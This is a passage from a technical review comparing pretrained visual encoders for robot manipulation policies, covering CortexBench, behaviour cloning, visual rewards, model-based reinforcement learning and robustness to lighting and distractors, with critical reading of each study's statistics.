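| Fold a towel | 4 | 0 |
| Total out of 50 | 28 (56%) | 12 (24%) |

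The gap between R3M's and CLIP's totals is too large to be luck, though the lettuce task is the only one with a clear difference on its own. R3M was therefore more useful than CLIP in that apartment with that small policy. The experiment didn't include a from-scratch policy for comparison, so it can't show how much either encoder helped.

### No encoder leads everywhere

*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduced CortexBench, a set of 17 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. Besides Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, these benchmarks include TriFinger, where a three-fingered robot reaches for or pushes a cube, and Mobile Pick, where a wheeled robot approaches a counter and picks something up. In the other two, a robot searches an unfamiliar home for a named type of object or for the place shown in a photograph.

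They also trained their own encoder, VC-1, using the same masked-patch loss as MVP on 5.6 million images from ImageNet and more than 4,000 hours of video. All the encoders in the table are frozen except the one in the first row, a vision transformer trained from scratch.

| Encoder | Adroit | MetaWorld | TriFinger | Mobile Pick | DeepMind Control | Object search | Photo search | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
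| None (from scratch) | 44.0 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 43.5 | 28.5 | 62.5 | 47.4 |
| CLIP | 47.3 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| VIP | 54.0 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 7.2 | 72.5 | 26.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| R3M | 73.3 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 33.2 | 81.1 | 22.7 | 30.6 | 58.0 |
| MVP (large) | 53.3 | 87.5 | 74.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| VC-1 | 59.3 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 60.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 |

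VC-1 has the highest mean, but only by 1.2 points over MVP, and the ranking depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On the three benchmarks where a fixed robot handles objects (Adroit, MetaWorld and TriFinger), R3M averages 79.5 and VC-1 73.3. Adding Mobile Pick puts VC-1 ahead, 70.8 to 67.9. R3M also did worse than no pretraining on Mobile Pick and both kinds of search. In these three tasks, the policy learns from far more experience than a few dozen demonstrations, either through reinforcement learning or from a very large set of demonstrations.

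More pretraining data helped on average, but hardly at all for manipulation. A large encoder trained on Ego4D alone averaged 63.5, while VC-1, trained on twice as many images, averaged 68.7. About three quarters of the gain came from the two search benchmarks. On the manipulation benchmarks (Adroit, MetaWorld, TriFinger and Mobile Pick), the average rose only from 70.1 to 70.8.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the encoder and the tasks are the same. R3M scored 69.2% on five MetaWorld tasks in Nair and colleagues' tests and 96.0% on the same five in CortexBench. The lower figure averages over several camera positions and includes policies trained on as few as five demonstrations. This 27-point difference is larger than most reported gaps between encoders.

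Majumdar and colleagues also adapted VC-1 to each benchmark. Fine-tuning the whole encoder along with the policy raised success on Mobile Pick from 63.2% to 74.0%. But it lowered success from 88.8% to 22.7% on MetaWorld and from 59.3% to 15.9% on Adroit, probably because an encoder with 307 million weights overfits to a few dozen demonstrations.

It worked better there to continue VC-1's pretraining on frames from the demonstrations, still filling in masked patches, and then freeze the encoder again. Success rose to 96.0% on MetaWorld and 72.0% on Adroit, practically level with R3M. Part of R3M's lead over masked encoders may therefore come from how much the simulator's images differed from those encoders' pretraining data. More pixel reconstruction shouldn't have helped this much if pixel reconstruction itself were the problem.

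### Weak baselines and curated pictures

A weak from-scratch policy can make pretrained encoders look more useful than they are. The from-scratch policy in CortexBench is a vision transformer with 86 million weights, a design known to need a lot of training data. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) found that a carefully designed from-scratch policy was competitive with methods that use pretrained encoders, according to the summary by Hu and colleagues in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*. Some of the 20-point advantage in the R3M experiments could therefore come from a weak from-scratch baseline.

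Another unsettled question was whether videos of people handling things, such as the Ego4D videos that R3M, VIP and MVP all relied on, are the right pretraining data. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) tested this by training the same masked encoder on one million images from each of five datasets. These were ImageNet, Ego4D, Kinetics (curated YouTube videos of human actions), 100 Days of Hands (curated YouTube videos of hands at work) and RoboNet (footage of robot arms moving objects in bins).

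They then fine-tuned each encoder on three tasks for a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations per task. Stacking used the same blocks in training and testing, but pouring and toasting used new objects at test time. They also tested each encoder on 13 simulated tasks.

| Pretraining images | Stacking (%) | Pouring (%) | Toasting (%) | Real average (%) | Simulation average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
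| ImageNet | 68 | 44 | 10 | 41 | 72 |
| Kinetics | 72 | 50 | 10 | 44 | 69 |
| 100 Days of Hands | 55 | 19 | 40 | 38 | 67 |
| Ego4D | 64 | 19 | 0 | 28 | 74 |
| RoboNet | 76 | 13 | 0 | 30 | 65 |

Dasari and colleagues conclude that the curated collections (the first three rows) make better encoders than Ego4D or RoboNet, and that the variety of the images matters more than their number. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each real average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 12-point gap between the two groups is just under twice its own standard error. But they found the same pattern with a second pretraining method, which makes it more believable.

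The gap also comes entirely from the tasks with new objects. On stacking, the three curated collections average 65%, while Ego4D and RoboNet average 70%. If the gap is real, it reflects how well the encoders handle unfamiliar objects. The choice of pretraining images made no clear difference in an unchanged scene.

Ego4D ranked first on the simulated tasks but last on the real robot. Across all the encoders in the study, simulated success accounted for 32% of the variation in real success. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, so Dasari and colleagues go too far in calling the two almost entirely uncorrelated, but the correlation is too weak to pick between encoders a few points apart. Majumdar and colleagues ran VC-1 and MVP on two real robots and found the same order as in their simulations. On the four tasks for a Franka arm, VC-1 succeeded 70% of the time and MVP 55%, each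 with an uncertainty of more than 10 points.

### One encoder, three ways of learning

So far the policy has mostly learned by cloning an expert. Hu and colleagues tested whether an encoder that works well for cloning also works well for other ways of learning. They froze 14 encoders, nine ResNets and five vision transformers, and used them on 21 tasks: eight from MetaWorld, eight from another simulator called Robosuite and five from Franka Kitchen. The policy received a single camera image and no joint readings, so all its information about the scene and its own arm came through the encoder.

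The three ways of learning were:

- Behaviour cloning, with up to 25 or 50 demonstrations depending on the simulator.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things out for three million steps and a programmer's formula scores its progress.
- Learning from a visual reward, in which the robot also learns mostly by trying things out, but has one demonstration, and its score depends on how closely its own images resemble the expert's.

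The visual reward depends on distances in the embedding. Let z_t be the embedding of frame t of the robot's attempt, and e_s the embedding of frame s of the demonstration. The cost of pairing them is

C(t, s) = 1 − cos(z_t, e_s)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the cost is zero when they point the same way. An algorithm then looks for the cheapest way to match the whole attempt with the whole demonstration. It gives each pair a weight μ(t, s), and every frame on either side must have the same total weight. The reward for frame t is

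r_t = −Σ C(t, s) μ(t, s), summed over s

A robot that stands still receives larger penalties than one that passes through the same stages as the expert, as long as those stages have distinct embeddings.

Under behaviour cloning, R3M performed best overall across the 21 tasks, though not in every simulator. VICRegL, which was not designed for robots, came close behind. It learns only from ImageNet photographs, using a loss that covers both the whole image and individual regions. ResNets tended to beat vision transformers, even though the transformers were larger.

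With the visual reward, R3M fell to second worst, with a success rate of 25%. The masked autoencoder, trained with the same method as MVP but on ImageNet, scored close to zero in all three simulators, even though the procedure starts by cloning the demonstration and keeps cloning as part of its training. The encoders that did well, such as MoCo and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), all learn to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture.

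Reinforcement learning gave no stable ranking. CLIP did very well on MetaWorld but was the worst encoder on Robosuite, while PixPro came second to last on MetaWorld and near the top on Robosuite. Dong and colleagues later found that rankings also differ between simulators under behaviour cloning. Under reinforcement learning, however, the order changed even within one simulator. When Hu and colleagues repeated the MetaWorld experiment with six new random seeds, most scores shifted a lot, and R3M's moved by about 25 points. They estimate that reliably comparing two encoders would take 40 or more training runs. Rankings based on five or six reinforcement learning runs per encoder therefore probably reflect a good deal of noise.

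### Why cloning and visual rewards need different features

A policy trained by behavior cloning learns its own weights, so it can amplify a weak feature, ignore a strong one and subtract anything constant. The visual reward has no trainable weights between the embedding and the score, so each number in the embedding counts at whatever scale the encoder gave it.

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, a constant 100 and the distance x that the gripper has travelled, from 0 to 10 cm. This encoder is perfect for cloning because a policy can use x directly. But the embeddings at the start and end of the task are (100, 0) and (100, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so the penalty for matching the start to the end is only 0.005. An approximate matching algorithm can easily miss a difference that small, and a slight change in some other feature would outweigh it.

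Something like this seems to happen with the masked autoencoder. Hu and colleagues matched frames from two expert runs of the same door-opening task. The first frames of one run should pair with the first frames of the other, and so on to the end. The frames paired this way with MoCo's features, but with the masked autoencoder's features, each frame was about equally similar to every frame of the other run. Hu and colleagues suggest that the masked autoencoder's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction.

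R3M's poor result is more surprising, because part of its loss is supposed to make distance in the embedding follow distance in time. Ma and colleagues had already found that a planner using R3M's distances often went wrong. R3M may have scored low here because it trains with straight-line distance, while this reward uses angles.

In Franka Kitchen, Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each encoder's features to predict 57 numbers describing the environment state, including joint positions, object locations, gripper pose and the gripper's distance from the object. Encoders with lower probe error gave better cloned policies (correlation −0.78). For the visual reward, the best predictor was how well an encoder groups ImageNet photographs by content, measured by labelling each photograph from its nearest neighbours in the embedding, with no further training. The accuracy of these labels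 had a correlation of 0.91 with success across all three simulators.

Success at cloning therefore correlates with how well a weighted sum of the features can recover the state, while success with visual rewards correlates with how meaningful the raw distances between features are. Both correlations are less reliable than they look. The second covers only the ten encoders trained on ImageNet, and one of them, the masked autoencoder, is an outlier, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 27.4% and almost no success. That outlier alone could account for much of the correlation.

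The first comes from a kitchen where only the arm's starting pose changes between episodes. The policy had no joint readings, so it had to work out the arm's position from the image, and an encoder that represents the arm clearly would have helped both the probe and the policy. The correlation could therefore hold even if the encoders differed only in how well they represent the arm.

### Learning with a model of the world

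In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns what its actions do only by taking them. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and its reward, so the robot can also practise or plan using predicted experience. A good encoder should help this model learn faster.

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider et al., 2024) found that pretrained encoders did not help model-based reinforcement learning. It tested two leading algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on ten tasks: five from DeepMind Control, four manipulation tasks such as stacking cubes and plugging in a charger, and one that involves collecting objects in a simple 3D world. The frozen encoders included R3M, VIP, VC-1, CLIP and DINOv2, each followed by one trainable linear layer. Training lasted three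 to five million steps, and the colours, sizes or arrangements of objects varied between episodes.

In most cases, an encoder learned from scratch trained at least as quickly as a pretrained one. It even beat autoencoders that Schneider and colleagues had pretrained on images from the tasks themselves, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the result. They note that Hansen and colleagues, using data augmentation, had earlier found something similar for imitation learning and for reinforcement learning without a world model.

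To find out why, Schneider and colleagues examined world models trained to swing up a pendulum. Models with pretrained encoders predicted the next situation about as well as the others but tended to be worse at predicting the reward. Across encoders, larger reward errors went with lower task scores (correlation −0.66). The correlation for errors in predicting the next situation was −0.22, which could easily be chance. In plots of the models' internal states, high-reward and low-reward situations were separated with the encoder trained from scratch but mixed together with the pretrained encoders.

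This makes sense if the reward defines what matters for the task. An encoder trained with the world model is corrected whenever the model mispredicts the reward, which happens many times over a million steps, whereas a frozen encoder is never corrected. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the reward errors come from a single simple task and one encoder performed badly despite having low reward errors.

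Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replied in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier tests had been too mild and that freezing the encoder had limited its performance. They tested DINOv2 and CLIP in DreamerV3 frozen, with the last quarter of the layers fine-tuned, and fully fine-tuned. The tasks were picking up household objects from a table and driving on a simulated motorway, and each version had three training runs.

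In the training scenes, the reply's results mostly match those of the paper it answers. On the table-top task, the learning curves were almost identical for the first 200,000 steps, and most agents finished at about the same level as the one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning didn't speed up learning either. On the driving task, the curves were also similar at first, but the two fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 finished highest and frozen CLIP finished well below everything else.

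Jones and colleagues suggest that a better encoder doesn't speed up training because learning to see isn't the slow part. The part of the world model that reconstructs images settled within 25,000 steps for every encoder, including the one trained from scratch, while the part that predicts what happens next took about 150,000. Their disagreement with Schneider and colleagues is about changed scenes. Schneider and colleagues found the from-scratch encoder ahead on colours and arrangements held out from training, while Jones and colleagues report a large advantage for pretrained encoders when the table texture or the weather is of a kind the agent never saw in training.

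Together with CortexBench, these results suggest that pretraining mainly makes up for scarce robot data. A pretrained encoder helps a lot when there are only a few dozen demonstrations, too few for the policy to learn useful visual features from scratch. A task-specific encoder can catch up over a million steps of practice, and its training signal depends on which features matter for the task.

### Pegs and books

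In most of the tasks so far, such as opening a drawer or pushing a button, the gripper can be a centimetre off and still succeed. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (Kim, Jayaraman and Posa, 2026) studies insertion, where a few millimetres determine whether the attempt succeeds.

In one simulated task, the robot pushes a square peg, 1.5 to 3 cm across, into a hole with 3 to 15 mm of tolerance. In the other, it pushes a book into a shelf gap that is 3.5 mm too narrow, so it has to pry the neighbouring books apart. A third task repeats the book insertion with a real robot. The sizes and colours of the held objects vary in all three.

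The from-scratch policy was a strong one. It used a small ResNet and received depth measurements and the robot's recent actions as well as the image. Kim and colleagues then added one further source of information at a time:

- Patch features from DINOv2 or from Theia, an encoder for robots that combines what DINOv2, CLIP and another vision transformer have learned.
- A mask that outlines the held object, either exact or estimated by a segmentation network.
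- A contact map, which shows where the held object touches its surroundings or nearly does, how wide the remaining gaps are and which way the surfaces face. This too was either exact or estimated, in this case from depth images.

The policy kept its own view of the scene in every version, so the test measures whether a pretrained encoder adds anything to what the policy can learn for itself. For each simulated task and number of demonstrations, policies were trained on five random sets of demonstrations, and each policy was run in 300 new layouts.

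In simulation, neither of the general-purpose encoders, DINOv2 and Theia, beat the from-scratch policy at inserting books, and Theia didn't beat it at inserting pegs at any tolerance. Object masks helped a lot with books but not with pegs, where the robot's view of the critical surfaces is blocked at the crucial moment. The exact contact map was among the best options in every simulated test, and for pegs it was the only one that clearly beat the from-scratch policy at every tolerance.

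On the real robot, by contrast, Theia improved success substantially with both 192 and 288 demonstrations, although each result rests on only 30 trials. The estimated contact map clearly helped only when combined with the mask. Kim and colleagues suspect that Theia is at a disadvantage with simulated images because it learned from real photographs. If they are right, the many comparisons in simulation of encoders trained on photographs may understate what these encoders can do.

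The simulated book task is still the most informative result here about relevance. The book's outline was visible in the camera image, yet a policy that received the outline directly did much better than the from-scratch policy. The from-scratch policy therefore had room to improve by making better use of the image. DINOv2's features may well have contained the outline, but adding them didn't help. This could be partly because Kim and colleagues shrank the features to a grid of 12 by 15 patches, each covering a fifteenth of the image's width, which is coarse for a task that depends on millimetres.

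### What success says about relevance

A high success rate can come from sources other than the encoder. CortexBench checks for this by including a frozen network with random weights. On MetaWorld this network scored 0.5%, against 96.0% for R3M. On TriFinger it scored 57.8%, more than the vision transformer trained from scratch and close to CLIP's 62.0%. The TriFinger policy also receives joint readings and a specified goal, and it can apparently reach 57.8% with those and very poor vision. CLIP's score is therefore weak evidence that it captures what matters for moving a cube.

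The MetaWorld result is evidence that the embedding contains information about one property of one object, its position, and that the policy uses this information. The object starts in a new place each episode, and the robot can't get the object's current position from the joint readings or the demonstrations. A policy that succeeds 96% of the time must be getting it from the embedding, either directly or through something that moves with the object, such as its shadow.

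The Franka Kitchen results from Parisi and Hu are much weaker evidence that the encoders capture task-relevant features. The microwave never moves in their versions, so a policy that knows where its own arm is can open the door without knowing where the microwave is. Nair and colleagues moved the furniture between episodes, which makes their version a better test. The table, walls and lighting stay the same in nearly all of these experiments, so a policy can rely on them without performing worse.

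One of Dasari and colleagues' experiments indicates that policies can score well in an unchanged scene and still fail often when something moves. Their block-stacking policies succeeded about 67% of the time on average. When a person pushed the block away just before the gripper closed on it, success fell to 24%, and to 10% for policies trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some policies may have kept reaching for the block's original position. Others may have detected the move but failed to recover because no demonstration included a second attempt.

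## What happens when distractors, lighting or textures change?

A robot has to move differently when someone pushes a block away, but not when the scene gets a new lamp or a patterned tablecloth. A policy that relied only on task-relevant features would therefore work as well with the new lamp or tablecloth as without it. Policies built on pretrained encoders often do worse after such changes, and some fail most of the trials they used to pass, even when the change would hardly slow a person down. The encoder that does best in the training scene is often not the one that holds up best when the scene changes.

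### Fifteen encoders, ten altered scenes

Burns, Witzel and colleagues trained policies on 15 frozen encoders, then ran them without further training in scenes that looked different (*What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, 2023; presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, 2024).

The ten tasks come from two simulators. In Franka Kitchen, the robot opens a microwave, slides one cabinet open, pulls another open, turns a knob and switches on a light. In MetaWorld, it puts a ring on a peg, moves an object between bins, presses a button, opens a drawer and hammers a nail. The kitchen or the objects start in a new position each episode, so a policy can't succeed by repeating the same movement.

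Burns and colleagues trained the policies as in the R3M experiments, with a two-layer network that receives the embedding and the robot's joint readings and learns from ten demonstrations. They trained 60 policies per encoder, one for each combination of ten tasks, two camera positions and three random seeds. They then tested each policy in its training scene and in ten altered versions of it. Three of these versions add one, three or nine household objects, and the other seven change the lighting or the textures of objects and surroundings. Across all encoders, this gives 9,000 combinations of policy and altered scene.

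The encoders differ in design, pretraining images and loss. They also differ in how much their training distorted the colours of its images.

| Pretraining | Vision transformers | ResNets | Colour distortion in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Two, one of them trained on Stylized ImageNet | One | None added |
| Matching altered copies of ImageNet photographs | DINO, MoCo-v3 (small and base) | DINO, MoCo-v3 | Strong |
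| Filling in masked patches | Masked autoencoder on ImageNet, MVP (small and base) | | None |
| Video of people, with R3M's or VIP's loss | | R3M, VIP | None |
| Captioned web images | CLIP | | None |
| 142 million curated images | DINOv2 (small) | | Strong |

Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, designed to make a network recognise objects by their shape.

### The leaders change

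In the training scenes, R3M and VIP clearly outperformed the encoders trained on ImageNet. In the altered scenes, the best of the four encoders designed for manipulation or control ranked only seventh of the 15. The small DINO transformer, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, outperformed R3M, VIP and MVP on almost every type of change, although R3M and VIP were trained on more than three times as many images, all from videos of people.

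The small version of MVP had the largest drop. Its average success rate fell from 39.86% in the training scenes to 6.63% in the altered ones, a loss of about five-sixths. Pretraining on pictures of people using their hands evidently didn't make it robust to changes in lighting or texture.

DINO beat the manipulation encoders in every setting except MetaWorld with added objects. Burns and colleagues point out that this score averages over one, three and nine added objects, which favours encoders that already did well in the training scene. For example, encoder A might succeed 90% of the time in the training scene, and 80%, 65% and 35% of the time as objects are added, while encoder B starts at 60% and scores 58%, 55% and 52%. A would have the better average, 60% against 55%, even though it loses 55 points with nine objects and B loses only 8. In the actual results, the success rates of several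 transformers trained without labels fell less than those of R3M and VIP as the number of objects grew.

Which encoder counts as more robust therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A is the better choice for a slightly cluttered table. The size of the drop is more informative about whether the features leave out or separate what is irrelevant, and B's drop is much smaller.

These results are all for frozen encoders. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders in Franka Kitchen, using 25 demonstrations instead of 10. The encoders not designed for manipulation still did better than those that were.

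### How a light that never changed can mislead a policy

The policy for the block by the window failed because brightness had varied with the block's position. In these experiments, the lighting was the same throughout the demonstrations, so it could not have predicted anything, but a policy can still come to depend on it.

Suppose the encoder outputs the block's position x and the brightness t, and the policy computes w₁x + w₂t + b. If t = 1 in every demonstration, the policy fits them as long as w₁ = 1 and w₂ + b = 0. Suppose random initialization sets w₂ to 3 and b to 0. While t = 1, changing w₂ has the same effect on the output as changing b by the same amount, so gradient descent moves both equally and stops at w₂ = 1.5 and b = −1.5. The policy is then perfect in the training scene, but doubling the brightness makes the gripper go 1.5 cm too far.

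The layer in R3M's policy network that rescales the features to a similar spread can make this worse. If a feature varied by only 0.01 during the demonstrations and a new lamp changes it by 0.1, the layer's output for that feature shifts by ten times the variation the policy learned from. An embedding may have hundreds of such features. Burns and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their policies followed the R3M recipe, so it may account for part of the drop in performance.

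On this account, an encoder whose output barely changes with the lighting protects the policy even if the policy has learned nothing about lighting. MoCo and DINO are trained for roughly this, by learning to match copies of a photograph that differ in colour, blur and other distortions. R3M and VIP were trained only with random crops, and MVP with no such alterations. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than whether the training used labels.

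That explanation can't be complete. A transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, with only crops and mirror images as alterations, also beat R3M and MVP in the altered scenes. DINOv2 did worse than its predecessor in both the training and the altered scenes, although it was trained with similar distortions on over a hundred times as many images. Parisi and colleagues also found that using colour distortion as the only alteration produced a poor encoder for most tasks in unchanged scenes.

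Architecture may matter as well. Transformers took six of the top seven places in the altered scenes. With the same data and loss, DINO's transformer did much better than its ResNet, while MoCo-v3's two versions performed about equally. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels also beat the corresponding ResNet, but it had the extra advantage of learning partly by imitating a larger network.

### Does attention outline objects?

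Of the properties Burns and colleagues tested, emergent segmentation best predicted which vision transformers still perform well when distractors, lighting or textures change. Emergent segmentation is the degree to which an encoder's attention outlines objects without being trained to do so.

In a transformer's last layer, the summary token gathers information from the patches, giving each patch a weight. The layer does this several times in parallel, with different weights each time. Burns and colleagues average these weights for each patch, enlarge the result to the size of the image and turn it into a mask that marks every pixel as object or background. They compare this mask, A, with the object's true outline, B, and score the match with the Jaccard index:

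J = (number of pixels in both A and B) / (number of pixels in A or B or both)

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a mug covers 2,000 pixels and the attention mask covers 3,000, with 1,500 of them on the mug, the two areas together cover 3,500 pixels and J = 1,500/3,500 = 0.43. A mask of 1,600 pixels that lies entirely on the mug scores 0.8. A mask that covers the whole mug and 8,000 pixels of the table around it scores 0.2, because attention to the background also lowers the score.

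The images for this test come from PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs with outlined objects. Scoring an encoder on this index requires no robot, demonstrations or further training.

Burns and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In the first, an encoder with a high segmentation score loses 37% of its success when distractors appear, while one with a low score loses 85%, and MVP's attention drifts to an added box of sugar. In the second, a policy built on MoCo-v3 succeeds in six of ten altered scenes and one built on MVP succeeds in three. These are chosen examples, so the correlation across all the transformers is better evidence.

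### How well did it predict robustness?

Across the ten vision transformers, the Jaccard index correlated strongly and positively with the average success rate in the altered scenes. Burns and colleagues compared the index with three other measurements.

Success in the training scene predicted robustness fairly well overall, but it was badly misleading for the small MVP model. Among transformers, ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a linear classifier on the frozen features, predicted robustness poorly.

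The third was shape bias, which is measured on images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another. It is the number of times a classifier names the object suggested by the shape, divided by the number of times it names either object. If it names the shape's object 30 times in 100, the texture's object 50 times and something else 20 times, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. Earlier work had found that ImageNet networks with more shape bias were more robust. Here, shape bias tracked robustness well among the ResNets but had little relation to it among the transformers.

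The ResNet result is weak evidence because it comes from only three encoders, which would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. Measuring shape bias requires a classifier trained on top of the encoder, and Burns and colleagues used only classifiers that were already available, which excluded R3M and VIP.

The same restriction makes the comparison among transformers uneven. Burns and colleagues could calculate the Jaccard index for all ten, but ImageNet accuracy and shape bias for only seven, because neither version of MVP nor the ImageNet masked autoencoder had a classifier. These three all learned by filling in masked patches, and one of them had the 6.63% score. The correlation for the Jaccard index therefore includes an extreme case that the other two correlations omit, and an extreme case can raise a correlation a great deal. Showing that segmentation predicts better would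 require calculating all the correlations on the same seven encoders.

Burns and colleagues found that the transformers with the highest scores still had the highest success rates as the number of added objects grew. They had themselves raised the objection that the score might help with new textures but not with distractors. The score measures how well an encoder's attention outlines objects in PASCAL photographs, but a distractor, such as a sugar box on the kitchen counter, is also an object, and the encoder has no information about which object a robot will need.

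Good segmentation may help because an encoder that separates objects from the background also separates them from each other, so the policy can ignore the sugar box more easily. But the experiment can't establish this, because the encoders also differ in loss, size and colour distortion, and nobody changed an encoder's segmentation while keeping the rest fixed. Good segmentation might be a by-product of the training that makes features robust. Later researchers retested the score, and Dong and colleagues proposed a different one, based on predicting the environment state.

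### Ten attempts at a screwdriver

Burns and colleagues also compared MVP on a real two-armed robot, ALOHA, with a MoCo-v3 transformer that was the same size but had a higher segmentation score. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver and passing it from one hand to the other, using four cameras. They counted only the pick-up in the test, where MVP succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts and MoCo-v3 in 4 of 10.

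If the two encoders were equally good, and four of the 20 attempts succeeded, all four successes would come from the same encoder about 9% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The design is a bigger problem than the number of attempts, because both the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light differed from the demonstrations. A policy could fail because it never learned to reach the new position, regardless of the lighting. Burns and colleagues observed that the MVP policy couldn't locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it badly. That fits the idea that MoCo-v3 represents objects better, but either change could have exposed the difference. Without success rates in the original set-up, we also can't rule out that MVP was the weaker encoder for this task even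 before the changes.

The encoders were probably not frozen either. Burns and colleagues used them as starting weights in the standard version of ACT, a method that trains the encoder along with the policy. If they followed that method exactly, the experiment compares the encoders as starting points for fine-tuning. Two encoders are too few to support the claim that the segmentation score predicts performance on real robots, but the result is modest evidence that MVP's weakness isn't confined to simulation.

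### Fourteen ways to disturb a scene

MVP did much better with distractors in another benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which varies 20 simulated tasks in 14 ways. The tasks range from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. The variations include changing the objects' colour, texture, size, friction and mass, changing the appearance of the table and walls, changing the light and camera position, and adding distractors.

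Two of the policies used frozen encoders, one R3M and one MVP, each followed by a small network with about three million trainable weights. They received four camera views, the arm's pose and a written instruction, and learned from 100 demonstrations per task. Changes in object colour, light colour, texture and camera position reduced their performance most. But distractors either did not affect the MVP policy's performance or slightly improved it, which Pumacay and colleagues attribute to MVP's pretraining on cluttered real scenes.

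MVP's apparent immunity to distractors is hard to reconcile with the results from Burns and colleagues, but it could be due to low starting scores and luck. A policy that seldom succeeds without disturbances has little room to get worse when they are added. PerAct, a policy that works with a 3D model of the scene, succeeded about 34.5% of the time without disturbances. The R3M and MVP policies generally did worse than the 3D ones, and they couldn't do the tasks that involved changes in friction or mass at all. Each policy was also trained with only one random seed.

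The 3D policies PerAct and RVT were more robust on average than the R3M and MVP policies. They handled camera changes well because they rebuild the scene from depth measurements. New colours still reduced their success, and distractors reduced it sharply. The R3M and MVP policies did not receive depth images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

When Pumacay and colleagues applied all the changes at once, success fell by at least 75% for every learned policy. PerAct's success rate dropped from 34.5% to 6.4%, and training on scenes with all the changes raised it to only about 27.5%. About a quarter of the loss remained even with suitable training data, which suggests that some of the altered tasks are harder and that not all of the loss comes from failing to ignore nuisances. An object of a different size needs a different grip, and a heavier one needs more force.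 Size and weight are task-relevant features by the definition used here, so a policy should not ignore them.

Pumacay and colleagues repeated four of the tasks on a real arm with 3D-printed objects. Changes that lowered success more in simulation also tended to lower it more in reality, and the simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones. On the real arm, changing the colour of the object the robot had to handle cut success by 82.6%, while changing its size made no difference or helped slightly. But these tests used PerAct, which learns its vision from scratch, so they are stronger evidence for the benchmark's realism than for any conclusion about R3M or MVP.

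### A lamp, a book and a toy tower

By 2026, real robots offered a better test of MVP. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* presents CAIP, an encoder that starts from the weights of SigLIP 2 and learns to match an image and an instruction with the hand movements that follow. It trains on about 32,000 hours of video from wearable cameras and 88 hours of robot data. The test robot has two arms with five-fingered hands. Its policies use a frozen encoder and learn from 200 demonstrations per task.

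Three of the tasks (turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts) were repeated in three altered scenes. One had an extra bulb that cast shadows across the workspace, another had dimmer light, and the third had a red book and a multicoloured toy tower in the workspace. The table gives average success rates for CAIP, MVP and the vision encoder of Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model that works with images and text.

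| Encoder | Original scene (%) | Extra bulb (%) | Dimmer light (%) | Two distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 encoder | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

MVP scored 16 points higher than the Qwen3.5 encoder in the original scene but lower in every altered scene. At dispensing soap, the MVP policy fell from 93.8% to 8.3% with the extra bulb on, and to 12.5% with the two distractors. The scores include fractions of a trial, so they apparently give partial credit. Each task had only 12 trials per condition, but drops this large are far too big to be noise.

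These results also rule out one explanation for MVP's failure in Burns and colleagues' tests, where policies received a single vector for the whole image, which might have mixed the distractors with everything else. Here the policy received a separate vector for every patch and could learn which to use, but MVP still failed. Tsagkas and colleagues found that adding an attention layer can make policies more robust, but access to the patches is evidently not enough in every set-up.

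CAIP has the highest success rate in all four columns, and the paper calls it the most robust of the three in absolute terms. That makes it the best choice of the three for a changed room. CAIP keeps 63% of its original success rate with the extra bulb, 53% in dimmer light and 65% with distractors, while the Qwen3.5 encoder keeps 62%, 67% and 79%. Training on hand movements clearly made CAIP better at these tasks, but there is no clear sign that this training made the policy less dependent on light or clutter than the Qwen3.5 encoder did. The Qwen3.5 percentages are unreliable, however, because its original score was low.

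Some of the most widely used encoders are missing from this test. Over six tasks in unchanged scenes, MVP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 scored almost the same (42.0%, 42.0% and 43.4%), while R3M scored 17.4%. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that encoders with such similar scores could still differ greatly when the lighting changes, but nobody has published results for DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 under changed lighting on this robot.

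### Pixels or features

MVP is trained to reconstruct missing pixels, which requires it to represent light and texture. Two studies from 2026 bear on whether this kind of training leads to fragile behaviour, although neither uses the encoder simply to supply visual features to a policy.

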